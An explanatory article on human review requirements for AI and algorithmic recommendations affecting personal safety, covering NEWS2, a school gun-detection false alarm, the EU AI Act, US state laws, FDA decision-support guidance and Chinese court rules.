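# Human review of AI recommendations that affect personal safety: which decisions need it, what "reference only" means, and how to escalate cases outside a tool's scope

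## What is a human review requirement?

A human review requirement is a rule that a specified kind of person must examine a recommendation from an AI system or other algorithmic tool before it takes effect, and has the power to reject it. Hospitals, police forces, schools and care agencies adopt such rules for tools whose mistakes could injure or kill. The tool may be a machine-learning model that searches camera images for guns, or a printed chart on which a nurse adds up points. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise covers both AI and systems that run on fixed rules in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

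Many British hospitals grade how ill an adult patient is using the printed chart for the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). A nurse takes six readings: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. The further a reading is from normal, the more points it adds. A patient on extra oxygen gets two more points, and the total lies between 0 and 20. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a total of 0 to 4 as "low" clinical risk.

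A human review requirement puts a person's decision between a recommendation and the action that follows, because harm comes only with the action. A recommendation is any output that points to action or inaction, including a score, an alert or the absence of an alert. Suppose a nurse on an evening round adds up a score of 2, which the chart labels "low", for a man who is grey, sweating and frightened. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* notes that a patient with a heart attack may score below 5 and still need emergency care. Here the recommendation is the "low" on the chart, and the decision is the nurse's choice between ringing a doctor and leaving the man until the next round. The action is the doctor's visit, or the hours that pass without one.

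The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the score as "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement" and calls for an urgent clinical review whenever there is any concern about a patient, whatever the score. The wording favours caution, because staff concern overrides the score when the professional "considers it necessary to escalate care".

Both a low risk score and an experienced nurse's judgment can be badly wrong. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the urgency categories chosen by triage nurses with scores calculated from vital signs on arrival, using 361,927 adult visits to a Rome emergency department. Of the 4,238 patients who died or entered intensive care within 24 hours, 56.4% had a NEWS2 of 5 or more. The others had totals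 in the "low" band, though a single extreme reading would have raised an alert for some of them. The nurses distinguished these 4,238 patients from all other patients better than NEWS2 did, but they rated 417 of them (9.84%) non-urgent. The study does not measure what human review adds, because the nurses had the vital signs when they chose a category and nobody was reviewing a score.

### Which harms count

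A recommendation affects personal safety when following it could lead to injury, death, violence or self-harm, or could take away care that a person needs to stay safe. Loss of care is the easiest of these to overlook because the harm may not be immediate. For example, if an assessment tool cuts an old woman's home visits from four a day to two and she cannot get out of bed alone, the missing visits put her in danger. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, lists healthcare, driving, flying, power systems and military operations among the uses that directly affect safety.

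Tools that set loan terms or exam grades do financial or reputational harm. This harm can be grave, but a refund or a corrected record can often repair much of it, and there is usually time to appeal. An appeal cannot help someone who has died because of a delay, so the timing of review matters much more when a recommendation affects personal safety. The two kinds of harm can overlap, since a person who loses a benefit may then lose heating or medicine. Some of the failures described below come from a job centre and an exam regulator because the human's role there was the same as in safety cases. The next section covers which recommendations the law requires a human to review.

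### The seven parts of a complete requirement

A complete human review requirement has seven parts, and "A clinician must review the output" leaves out most of them. The Royal College's NEWS2 recommendations include nearly all seven.

| Part | What it settles | How NEWS2 handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which outputs or events start a review | A total of 1–4, 5–6, or 7 and over; a score of 3 on any one reading; any staff concern |
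| Reviewer | What kind of person reviews | A registered nurse for a low score, rising to a team with critical care skills for a high one |
| Material | What the reviewer examines | The patient, and a chart of the readings over time |
| Barred act | What may not happen before review | Nothing explicit; hospitals set the speed of response locally |
| Power to reject | Whether the reviewer can depart from the output | Concern overrides the score when staff want more care |
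| Record | What the reviewer writes down | The clinical response, on the same chart |
| Route | Where a case goes that the reviewer cannot settle | A local escalation policy that works day and night |

The fourth row has a gap because there is no act to forbid when the dangerous recommendation is to do nothing. The requirement has to set a time limit instead, such as the number of minutes within which a nurse must see the patient.

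When a tool prompts people to act, it matters a great deal which action a review requirement bars until the review is complete, as a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland showed in October 2025. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that scans camera images for firearms. According to the Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and the safety department notifies the police only if they validate it. An alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had received the same alert "for awareness", reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on a student who, The Baltimore Banner reported, was holding only a bag of chips.

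The reviewers got the case right in two minutes. But fifteen people received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the state inspector general's findings, and the procedure did not effectively stop one of them from setting off a police response alone. A school can bar staff from calling the police based only on an alert until a reviewer has validated it. It would still want to let a principal who sees a gun call them.

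Kenwood's review process had other weaknesses. The principal examined the image on a phone, and the inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The review material should have shown the reviewers' verdict on the same screen as the picture. The route was also unreliable, as the principal tried to reach safety staff and ended up talking to police. Records were incomplete too. The school system could publish a minute-by-minute account of the alert, but the inspector general could not verify that administrators had attended Omnilert training because nobody supplied attendance logs. Similarly, without a record of each review, an organisation cannot verify whether its reviewers ever reject anything.

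If only an alert can start a review, reviewers never see the cases a tool misses, and the gap is hard to notice because nothing happens. In January 2025, an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. NEWS2 reduces this risk because a nurse also assesses patients with low scores, and concern about a patient is enough to start a review.

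A human review requirement can be met on paper even when the reviewer lacks the training or power to correct the tool. In the Basque Country, judges and police use a scoring tool, EPV-R, to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. According to an EDPS briefing, many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret the score, and some followed it without critical evaluation. The briefing also gives two examples of reviewers without power. Employment advisers in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into support categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. When the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

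A reviewer in that position may be worse than no reviewer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Everyone else may assume the tool is under control.

### Before, during or after

A person can check a tool by examining every case before anything happens, by watching the tool work and stepping in, or by auditing a sample of cases afterwards. Not all of these checks are review requirements in this sense.

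Specialists call the first arrangement "human in the loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of a researcher who checks the patients that an AI system has selected for a clinical trial. Supervision is called "human on the loop", and their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle. They add "human in command", in which people keep ultimate authority over the system. Their example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions, would also fit "human in the loop". An organisation does better to write down who must do what, and before which action, than to rely on the labels.

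Only review before action ensures that somebody has considered the particular patient or suspect before the tool's output can do harm. For that reason, the EDPS calls the period before an output takes effect the critical window. The reviewer may still make the wrong decision.

Supervision can prevent harm if the supervisor notices the fault and intervenes effectively in the time available. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to supervise the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society therefore wants developers to show, under realistic conditions, that operators can detect a failure and take over in time to avoid an accident, allowing for low vigilance and competing tasks.

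An audit usually comes too late to help the people whose cases are in the sample. It protects people in later cases by exposing patterns that no single case reveals, such as a decline in a model's accuracy over several months. When harm develops slowly, an audit may also help people in the sample. For example, an auditor who finds within a week that someone's care visits were wrongly reduced may restore them before that person falls.

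Review before action causes delay, which Kandikatla and Radeljić note may hinder urgent decisions, such as those in medical emergencies. A pump that adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes cannot wait each time for a nurse, so it needs supervision instead. Many organisations will want more than one arrangement at once. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI tool's output for the individual patient while a clinical safety officer watches for emerging patterns of error.

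### Automation bias and the working vocabulary

All of this assumes that the reviewer forms her own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the tool did not flag. In the first case, the nurse reads "low" and puts the man's grey skin down to a bad night. In the second, she walks past his bed because no alert drew her attention to the problem. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the first happens because people anchor on a recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, and the second because working with automation lowers their vigilance. The second is harder for a review requirement to address, because a rule that applies only when the tool raises an alert does not cover problems the tool misses. A later section covers the experiments that measure how often reviewers catch a tool's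 mistakes.

Six more terms recur from here on.

*Reference-only use* means that the reviewer treats the recommendation as one input among others and makes the decision using their own judgement. A tool may be called advisory without being used that way. In 2017, police in Durham, England, deployed a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS notes that in practice they frequently followed the algorithm.

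A tool's *stated scope* is the set of users, people, inputs, settings and purposes for which its maker or owner says it may be used. The Royal College of Physicians rules out NEWS2 for children under 16 and pregnant women, because their bodies may respond differently to acute illness, and advises caution in patients with spinal cord injuries. A patient in either excluded group is an *out-of-scope case*, even though staff can still calculate a score.

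An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, as when the nurse rings the doctor about a patient who scored 2.

*Deferral* means that the tool withholds its recommendation and passes the case to a person. A paper chart cannot do this, and the EDPS warns against assuming that software will, because even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody built in a handover mechanism.

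*Escalation* means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority than the first reviewer. It starts with a person, whereas deferral starts with the tool. The nurse's call to the doctor is both an escalation and an override. If the doctor cannot explain the grey skin either, the next call goes to the critical care team.

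## Which recommendations must a human review?

The law requires human review of only some AI recommendations that could get someone hurt. The EU AI Act sets duties according to what a tool is for. California and Illinois have laws that name particular decisions, and AI developers add conditions in their contracts. Many dangerous recommendations fall outside all of these, so an organisation has to write its own rule for when they need human review.

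### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's rule on human oversight applies to tools that it classes as "high-risk". Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a tool effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the tool or sells it under its own name, has to supply it in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

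- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the tool with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

An overseer can have all of these abilities without checking each output before it takes effect. Suppose an AI tool ranks patients waiting in an emergency department, and a trained nurse watches the list and can change it. She can do everything Article 14 lists, yet a patient may drop to the bottom before she has looked at him. The Article also requires oversight to match the tool's risks and autonomy. A regulator might therefore reject this arrangement as too weak, but the text leaves this unclear. Of the seven parts of a complete requirement, Article 14 provides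 the power to reject but mostly leaves the trigger and the barred act unspecified.

The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can use the manual to warn nurses about over-reliance, but it cannot stop a hospital from giving one nurse more patients than she has time to check.

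Article 14(5) is much stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore be exempt from a check that would bind an airport operator, even though a mistaken match by police could lead to an armed arrest.

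The organisation using the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides would not qualify, because they lacked authority. If the deployer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately.

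Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Those logs may record what the tool recommended but not why a nurse rejected it, so a hospital that wants her reasons needs a separate record. Under the same Article, police who search recorded footage with biometric software may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output.

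### Which tools the Act covers

A tool can count as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's copy of *Article 6*. In the first, the tool is a product regulated by safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples.

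The European Union revised this route in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A safety component is now a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law. This change affects engineers who rely on AI to stop a press before it crushes a hand.

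An AI system can also be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas including law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For emergency services, the software vendor RAYVN summarises the entry as covering AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises responders, or triages emergency patients. The Act does not cover the NEWS2 paper chart because it is not an AI system, even though a misleading "low" rating on it can lead to a patient's death.

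A provider can argue that a tool listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this for tools that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect deviations from earlier decision patterns, or prepare material for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, and must document and register it. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, including health and behaviour. A tool that scores individual patients or suspects will therefore rarely qualify.

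Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class either. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidance as treating oversight as a requirement that follows from classification. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) similarly says that the classification of a recruitment tool depends on its actual influence on the decision, and that giving a human the formal final say will not necessarily change it. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by promising that someone would formally approve the tool's recommendations.

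That guidance is still a draft. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but it released *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, which expects adoption by the end of 2026. Legal 500 still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November. Once adopted, they will influence regulators, but the general-principles part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

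The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026, but the standards that providers need and the national authorities were both late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the rest were still in development. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

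A high-risk tool already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, this test applies to the tool's type and model, so a triage tool that a private clinic buys in 2029 could fall outside Article 14 if the provider first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

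### Laws that name the decision

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, governs health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. As enacted, it bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also covers software that doesn't use AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by replacing a machine-learning model with fixed rules.

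Under the ban on automated decisions, an insurer's software can still approve a scan without a physician, but a person must make any decision to deny, reduce or delay care. Wrongly approved treatment can injure people too, but the treating clinician has already judged it necessary. A wrongful automated denial would override the judgment of the only person who had examined the patient. The word "delay" also covers harm from requests that nobody formally refuses.

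Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 requires human review for some uses of AI in therapy and prohibits others. A licensed therapist may use AI to produce therapeutic recommendations or a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves them. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. Banning the conversations outright makes sense for safety because a client in crisis reads a chatbot's reply as soon as it appears, and a therapist who reads the transcript the next morning is too late to stop a harmful one.

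Both state laws specify who must review and what is prohibited, which makes them easier to follow than Article 14, but they are narrow. SB 1120 does not cover a hospital's own triage tool, and the Illinois law does not cover an alarm for deteriorating patients on a surgical ward. Nor do these requirements guarantee a careful review. A later section covers the definitions of adequate review that Colorado and California have written for other decisions.

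### Review as a condition of contract

A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the EU's high-risk class because classification depends on the use the provider intends, as Arthur Cox explains. A call-taker can still type a patient's symptoms into it. An organisation that adapts the chatbot for a use on the Annex III list can take on the provider's duties. For everyday use, however, the developer's own terms may be the only written rule that requires a professional to check the answer.

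Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a rule of this kind in its usage policy. The version that took effect in September 2025 lists healthcare, insurance and legal guidance among its high-risk uses. When a customer uses Claude in one of these areas for advice or recommendations that directly affect individuals, a qualified professional in the field must review the content or decision before the customer releases or finalises it. The customer must also disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses, so they may not cover a tool that shows its answers only to a hospital's staff.

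OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses does not include policing or engineering. However, Anthropic's rule is clearer about when review must happen, because OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" could mean checking every answer or only approving a template once a year.

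A contract term requiring human review protects patients only indirectly. The developer can close a customer's account for breaking the term, but it usually cannot see whether a doctor read the advice before the patient did. A hospital that relies on such a term still has to write down who reviews which recommendations and check that the reviews happen.

### Writing a trigger from the harm

An organisation can decide which recommendations a human must review by asking what would happen if the tool were wrong and everyone followed its advice. How bad would the harm be, and could anyone undo it? How soon would it happen? Could the person at risk object in time? The table applies these questions to four invented recommendations.

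| Recommendation | Severity if wrong | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time available | Can the person object? | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a caller with chest pain in the non-urgent queue | Death | No | Minutes | Barely; he may not know his ranking, and he may collapse | A clinician confirms before the call joins the queue; if none is free within a set time, the call counts as urgent |
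| Cut a woman's home care from four visits a day to two | A fall, missed medicine | The visits can resume, but a broken hip may never fully heal | Weeks | Only if someone tells her and an appeal is quick | An assessor sees her before the cut; all four visits continue until then |
| Postpone a crane inspection by six months | Several deaths | No | Weeks | No; the workers below do not know | An engineer approves before the date moves |
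| Check a ward patient's pulse and breathing once more tonight | Lost sleep, a nurse's time | Yes | Hours | Yes; he can decline | No review beforehand; an auditor checks a sample |

Whether a person must review a recommendation before it takes effect depends mostly on how severe the possible harm is and whether it can be reversed. It helps to judge reversibility by the injury rather than the decision. If a woman breaks her hip after her home visits are cut, restoring the visits will not undo the injury. An affected person's ability to object should lower the level of review only when they know about the recommendation, understand it and can reach someone who can change it before the harm occurs. Many people who most need protection cannot do all of these things.

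A dangerous recommendation still needs review when the deadline is short, but the organisation has to decide what happens if the reviewer is late. For the caller with chest pain, the safer default is to send an ambulance, while the crane inspection goes ahead on its original date.

A tool may need review for one output but not for the opposite one. If the emergency tool ranks a caller as urgent, waiting for a clinician's approval would add danger, although a needless dispatch may leave another caller waiting. SB 1120 treats approvals and denials differently for a similar reason. With other tools, both false alarms and missed threats are dangerous. A false gun alert brought armed police to a student at Kenwood High School, and a missed gun can lead to deaths, so a school has to plan for both errors. Filling in a separate row for each output, including "no action needed", shows these differences.

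### Why model confidence is a poor trigger

Many AI tools attach a confidence figure to each output. The figure estimates how likely the answer is to be right, but doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. If an organisation with few reviewers sends them only the uncertain cases, they may not see some cases where a mistake would cause serious harm.

Suppose the emergency tool is 98% confident that a caller is non-urgent, and the ward tool is 60% confident that a patient needs one more check. A rule that sends every output below 90% to a reviewer would delay the harmless check but send the call to the non-urgent queue without review. Even if the 98% is accurate, about 20 in every 1,000 such callers need urgent help.

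A tool's confidence figure may also be inaccurate, particularly for patients unlike those in the model's training data, and it cannot reflect signs that nobody entered. Software that receives only the six NEWS2 readings, for example, has no information about a man's grey skin or his fear. It is reasonable to add a case to the review list because confidence is low, but a case that is there because of the possible harm should stay there even when confidence is high.

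### Triggers that are too broad or too narrow

Reviewing every recommendation quickly becomes unmanageable. In the Rome emergency department study, about one adult visit in 85 ended in death or intensive care within 24 hours. If a hospital with similar patients required a doctor to countersign every NEWS2 score, at three minutes per patient, she would spend over four hours reviewing 85 patients, of whom on average about one would die or enter intensive care within 24 hours.

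A doctor with that workload has a strong incentive to sign recommendations without reading them. Her signature would then make the records look better without helping patients, and she would give the few dangerous cases the same glance as the rest. The hospital could stop requiring review of outputs that can do little harm, such as the recommendation for an extra check, and set aside time for reviewing the others.

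A trigger that covers only alerts has the opposite problem. If the same hospital required review only at a total of 5 or more, it would probably miss more than two in five of the patients in most danger, based on the Rome figures. The tool's output for those patients amounts to "no action needed", yet an inspector would still find every required review complete.

An example in the European Commission's draft guidelines shows that a legal trigger can have the same gap. In the example, a public authority's AI system that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammograms, is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside that entry in Annex III, provided its outputs meet a condition. It might still be high-risk for another reason, such as being a medical device. But a woman the second system overlooks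 may also miss a cancer screening, and she has no refusal to appeal.

Nobody can examine every negative output of a busy tool, so an organisation needs other ways to find the dangerous ones. It can let events outside the tool start a review, such as a nurse's concern, a relative's complaint, or a second emergency call from the same address. It can also put a time limit on each "no action needed", after which someone must check the patient again. With either method, staff can find an error while there is still time to help the patient.

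Random sampling shows how many cases these methods miss. If 1 in 200 of a tool's negative outputs is a dangerous miss, a reviewer who checks 100 of them at random has about a 39% chance of finding at least one miss, and needs to check about 600 to raise that chance to 95%. A monthly sample of 20 would usually contain none, and managers could easily mistake that for evidence that the tool is safe.

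## What does "for reference only" change?

Organisations often mark a tool "for reference only" when they want a person to review its output. The phrase can refer to a label on a screen or in a manual that tells users not to rely on the tool alone. It can also refer to a legal status, if the law treats advisory software differently from software that makes decisions, or to a working practice in which professionals weigh the recommendation against other evidence and reach their own view. Only the working practice counts as reference-only use, and a tool can have the label and the legal status even if professionals don't follow that practice.

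### The US test for advisory medical software

In the United States, legal status determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a piece of medical software as a device at all. Congress created an exemption for some advisory software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software is not a medical device under that section if its developer intends it:

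1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
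4. to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on any of them to diagnose or treat an individual patient

The software must meet all four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance does not bind the agency or developers, but it shows which products the FDA intends to pursue.

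The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, so advisory software may use it. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. It generally treats routine vital signs from separate clinical visits as information, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern.

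The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers, however good its explanations are. It also excludes software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement. Software that ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat or warns that two drugs interact can qualify.

The NEWS2 paper chart is outside this law because it is not software. If a hospital programmed the same sums into a system that sounded an alarm at a high total, the system would probably be a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts staff. Writing "for reference only" under the alarm would not change what the system does.

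### What the professional must be able to check

The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of reference-only use. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
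- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input

These disclosures give a doctor specific things to check. If her patient is 88 and the studies included nobody over 75, she has a reason to doubt the recommendation. If the software reports that it found no kidney test in the record, she can order one before she prescribes. The FDA expects this background even when the algorithm is complex or proprietary. It also wants developers to put the most important information first, because a doctor may not read a long document at all.

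In two of the FDA's examples, whether a tool passes depends on what it discloses to the doctor. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool passes because the doctor can open the full study reports, see how strong each study is, and find the ones that best match her patient. The depression tool fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so the doctor cannot check the ranking.

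A large dataset does not make up for missing details about a tool. In another example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables mattered most. She also cannot find out whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

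The criterion depends on what the software enables a professional to do, so a tool can pass even if no doctor ever opens the studies. If software passes all four criteria, the FDA does not regulate it as a device, and its developer does not have to show the agency that the recommendations are sound. The law relies on the professional to notice if they are not. A hospital that buys such a tool should therefore check it more carefully than its exempt status might suggest.

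### Why urgent tools fail the test

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, if software recommends giving a stroke patient a particular drug immediately, and the emergency doctor has two minutes to decide, she does not have time to read the twelve clinical trials it links to.

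The agency also argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. It cites only one source for this, a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems. Even if that paper exaggerates the bias, the argument about time is sound, because users can't review evidence without time to read it.

Urgent tools that fail the test remain medical devices. They are not banned, but the FDA can require evidence that they are safe and effective. This is sensible because when the doctor cannot check a tool's reasoning at the bedside, someone else has to check the tool beforehand.

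The FDA changed where urgency fits in the test when it revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. Previously, time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. The revision removed most of that language and made urgency a consideration under the fourth. One reference to the old approach remained, which might have been an oversight, according to an article in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted a reference of this kind when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Several examples in the guidance still say that urgent tools fail "Criterion 3 or 4", so urgency is not fully separated from the third criterion.

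### Tools that give a single answer

The FDA's January revision also relaxed its approach to software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease counted as a specific output and failed the third criterion, according to an earlier National Law Review article. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance drew criticism. The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists more explicit permission for single recommendations as one of the revision's three main changes.

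If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. This is not an exemption, and the agency could reverse the policy without any change in the law.

The guidance pairs each acceptable tool with a similar one that remains under oversight. In three of the pairs, the main difference is how soon someone must act.

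| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same kind of prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

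A doctor who learns that her patient has a high long-term risk of a heart attack can repeat the blood test, ask about his family and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, she has to decide immediately whether to send him to hospital. If it wrongly rates his risk as low, he could die before anyone checks again. The guidance does not specify a cutoff between 24 hours and the longer term, so the developer of a tool that predicts risk over two weeks would have to argue which category it belongs in.

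A single answer is harder to treat as one input among several. If the software recommends one drug instead of listing three, the doctor has to think of the alternatives herself. The developer also decides, before any doctor sees the patient, that only one option is appropriate. The FDA's condition that the software still meet the fourth criterion helps only if the doctor uses the information the software provides.

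### The Chinese and Japanese rules

China's Supreme People's Court uses almost the exact phrase "for reference only" in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The opinions took effect on 8 December 2022 and apply to courts nationwide. Some court decisions affect personal safety, such as whether to order a violent husband to stay away from his wife. Under Point 5, AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results may serve only as a reference for trial work or for supervising trials, and whoever makes the judgment is responsible for it. Users may also decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time.

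This is a stronger rule than a warning on a screen because it assigns the decision to a person and lets that person refuse the AI's recommendation. But point 10 of the same document encourages courts to develop software that warns when a judgment deviates from others. A judge can therefore refuse a recommendation and still set off a warning to her court's management. The document does not specify what happens next. If she has to explain every unusual judgment but never a typical one, disagreeing with the AI is harder for her than agreeing.

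Shanghai's courts have built a warning system of this kind. According to the Shanghai High People's Court's procurement requirements for the second phase of its "digital court", the project began in 2023 by supervising trials and systematically flags flaws in cases. The court now wants to extend it to help judges while they handle cases. Such alerts can catch real mistakes, but the procurement document does not show whether judges change sound decisions to avoid alerts.

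The 2022 opinion remains the main official guidance. An overview by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government finds no dedicated Chinese legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and reports that training is neither mandatory nor systematic. Researchers and judges still worry about the judge's role. In May 2026, a group from a Shenzhen court and three research institutions published *Guidelines for the Application of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field* (Meng and Liu, 2026). It warns that AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps themselves, could hollow out judges' core powers. A judge might formally sign every judgment after software has already selected the evidence and settled the reasoning.

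Some scholars object to limiting AI to an assistant's role. *Review and Reshaping of the Application Positioning of Judicial Artificial Intelligence* accepts that this limit is relatively reasonable at present, but argues that it rests on a biased understanding of what human judging involves. The objection has some force, since human judges also make mistakes, but it does not help a court decide whether its judges are reviewing current AI recommendations properly.

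China's health authorities have gone further than "reference only" for some tasks. The National Health Commission's *New rules in pipeline to overhaul e-healthcare* (2021) described draft rules requiring online physicians to authenticate their identity, so that neither a substitute nor AI software could take their place. The commission and the national administration of traditional Chinese medicine issued the final version, the *Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment* (2022), in February. It keeps the ban on AI replacing the physician and also forbids automatically generated prescriptions.

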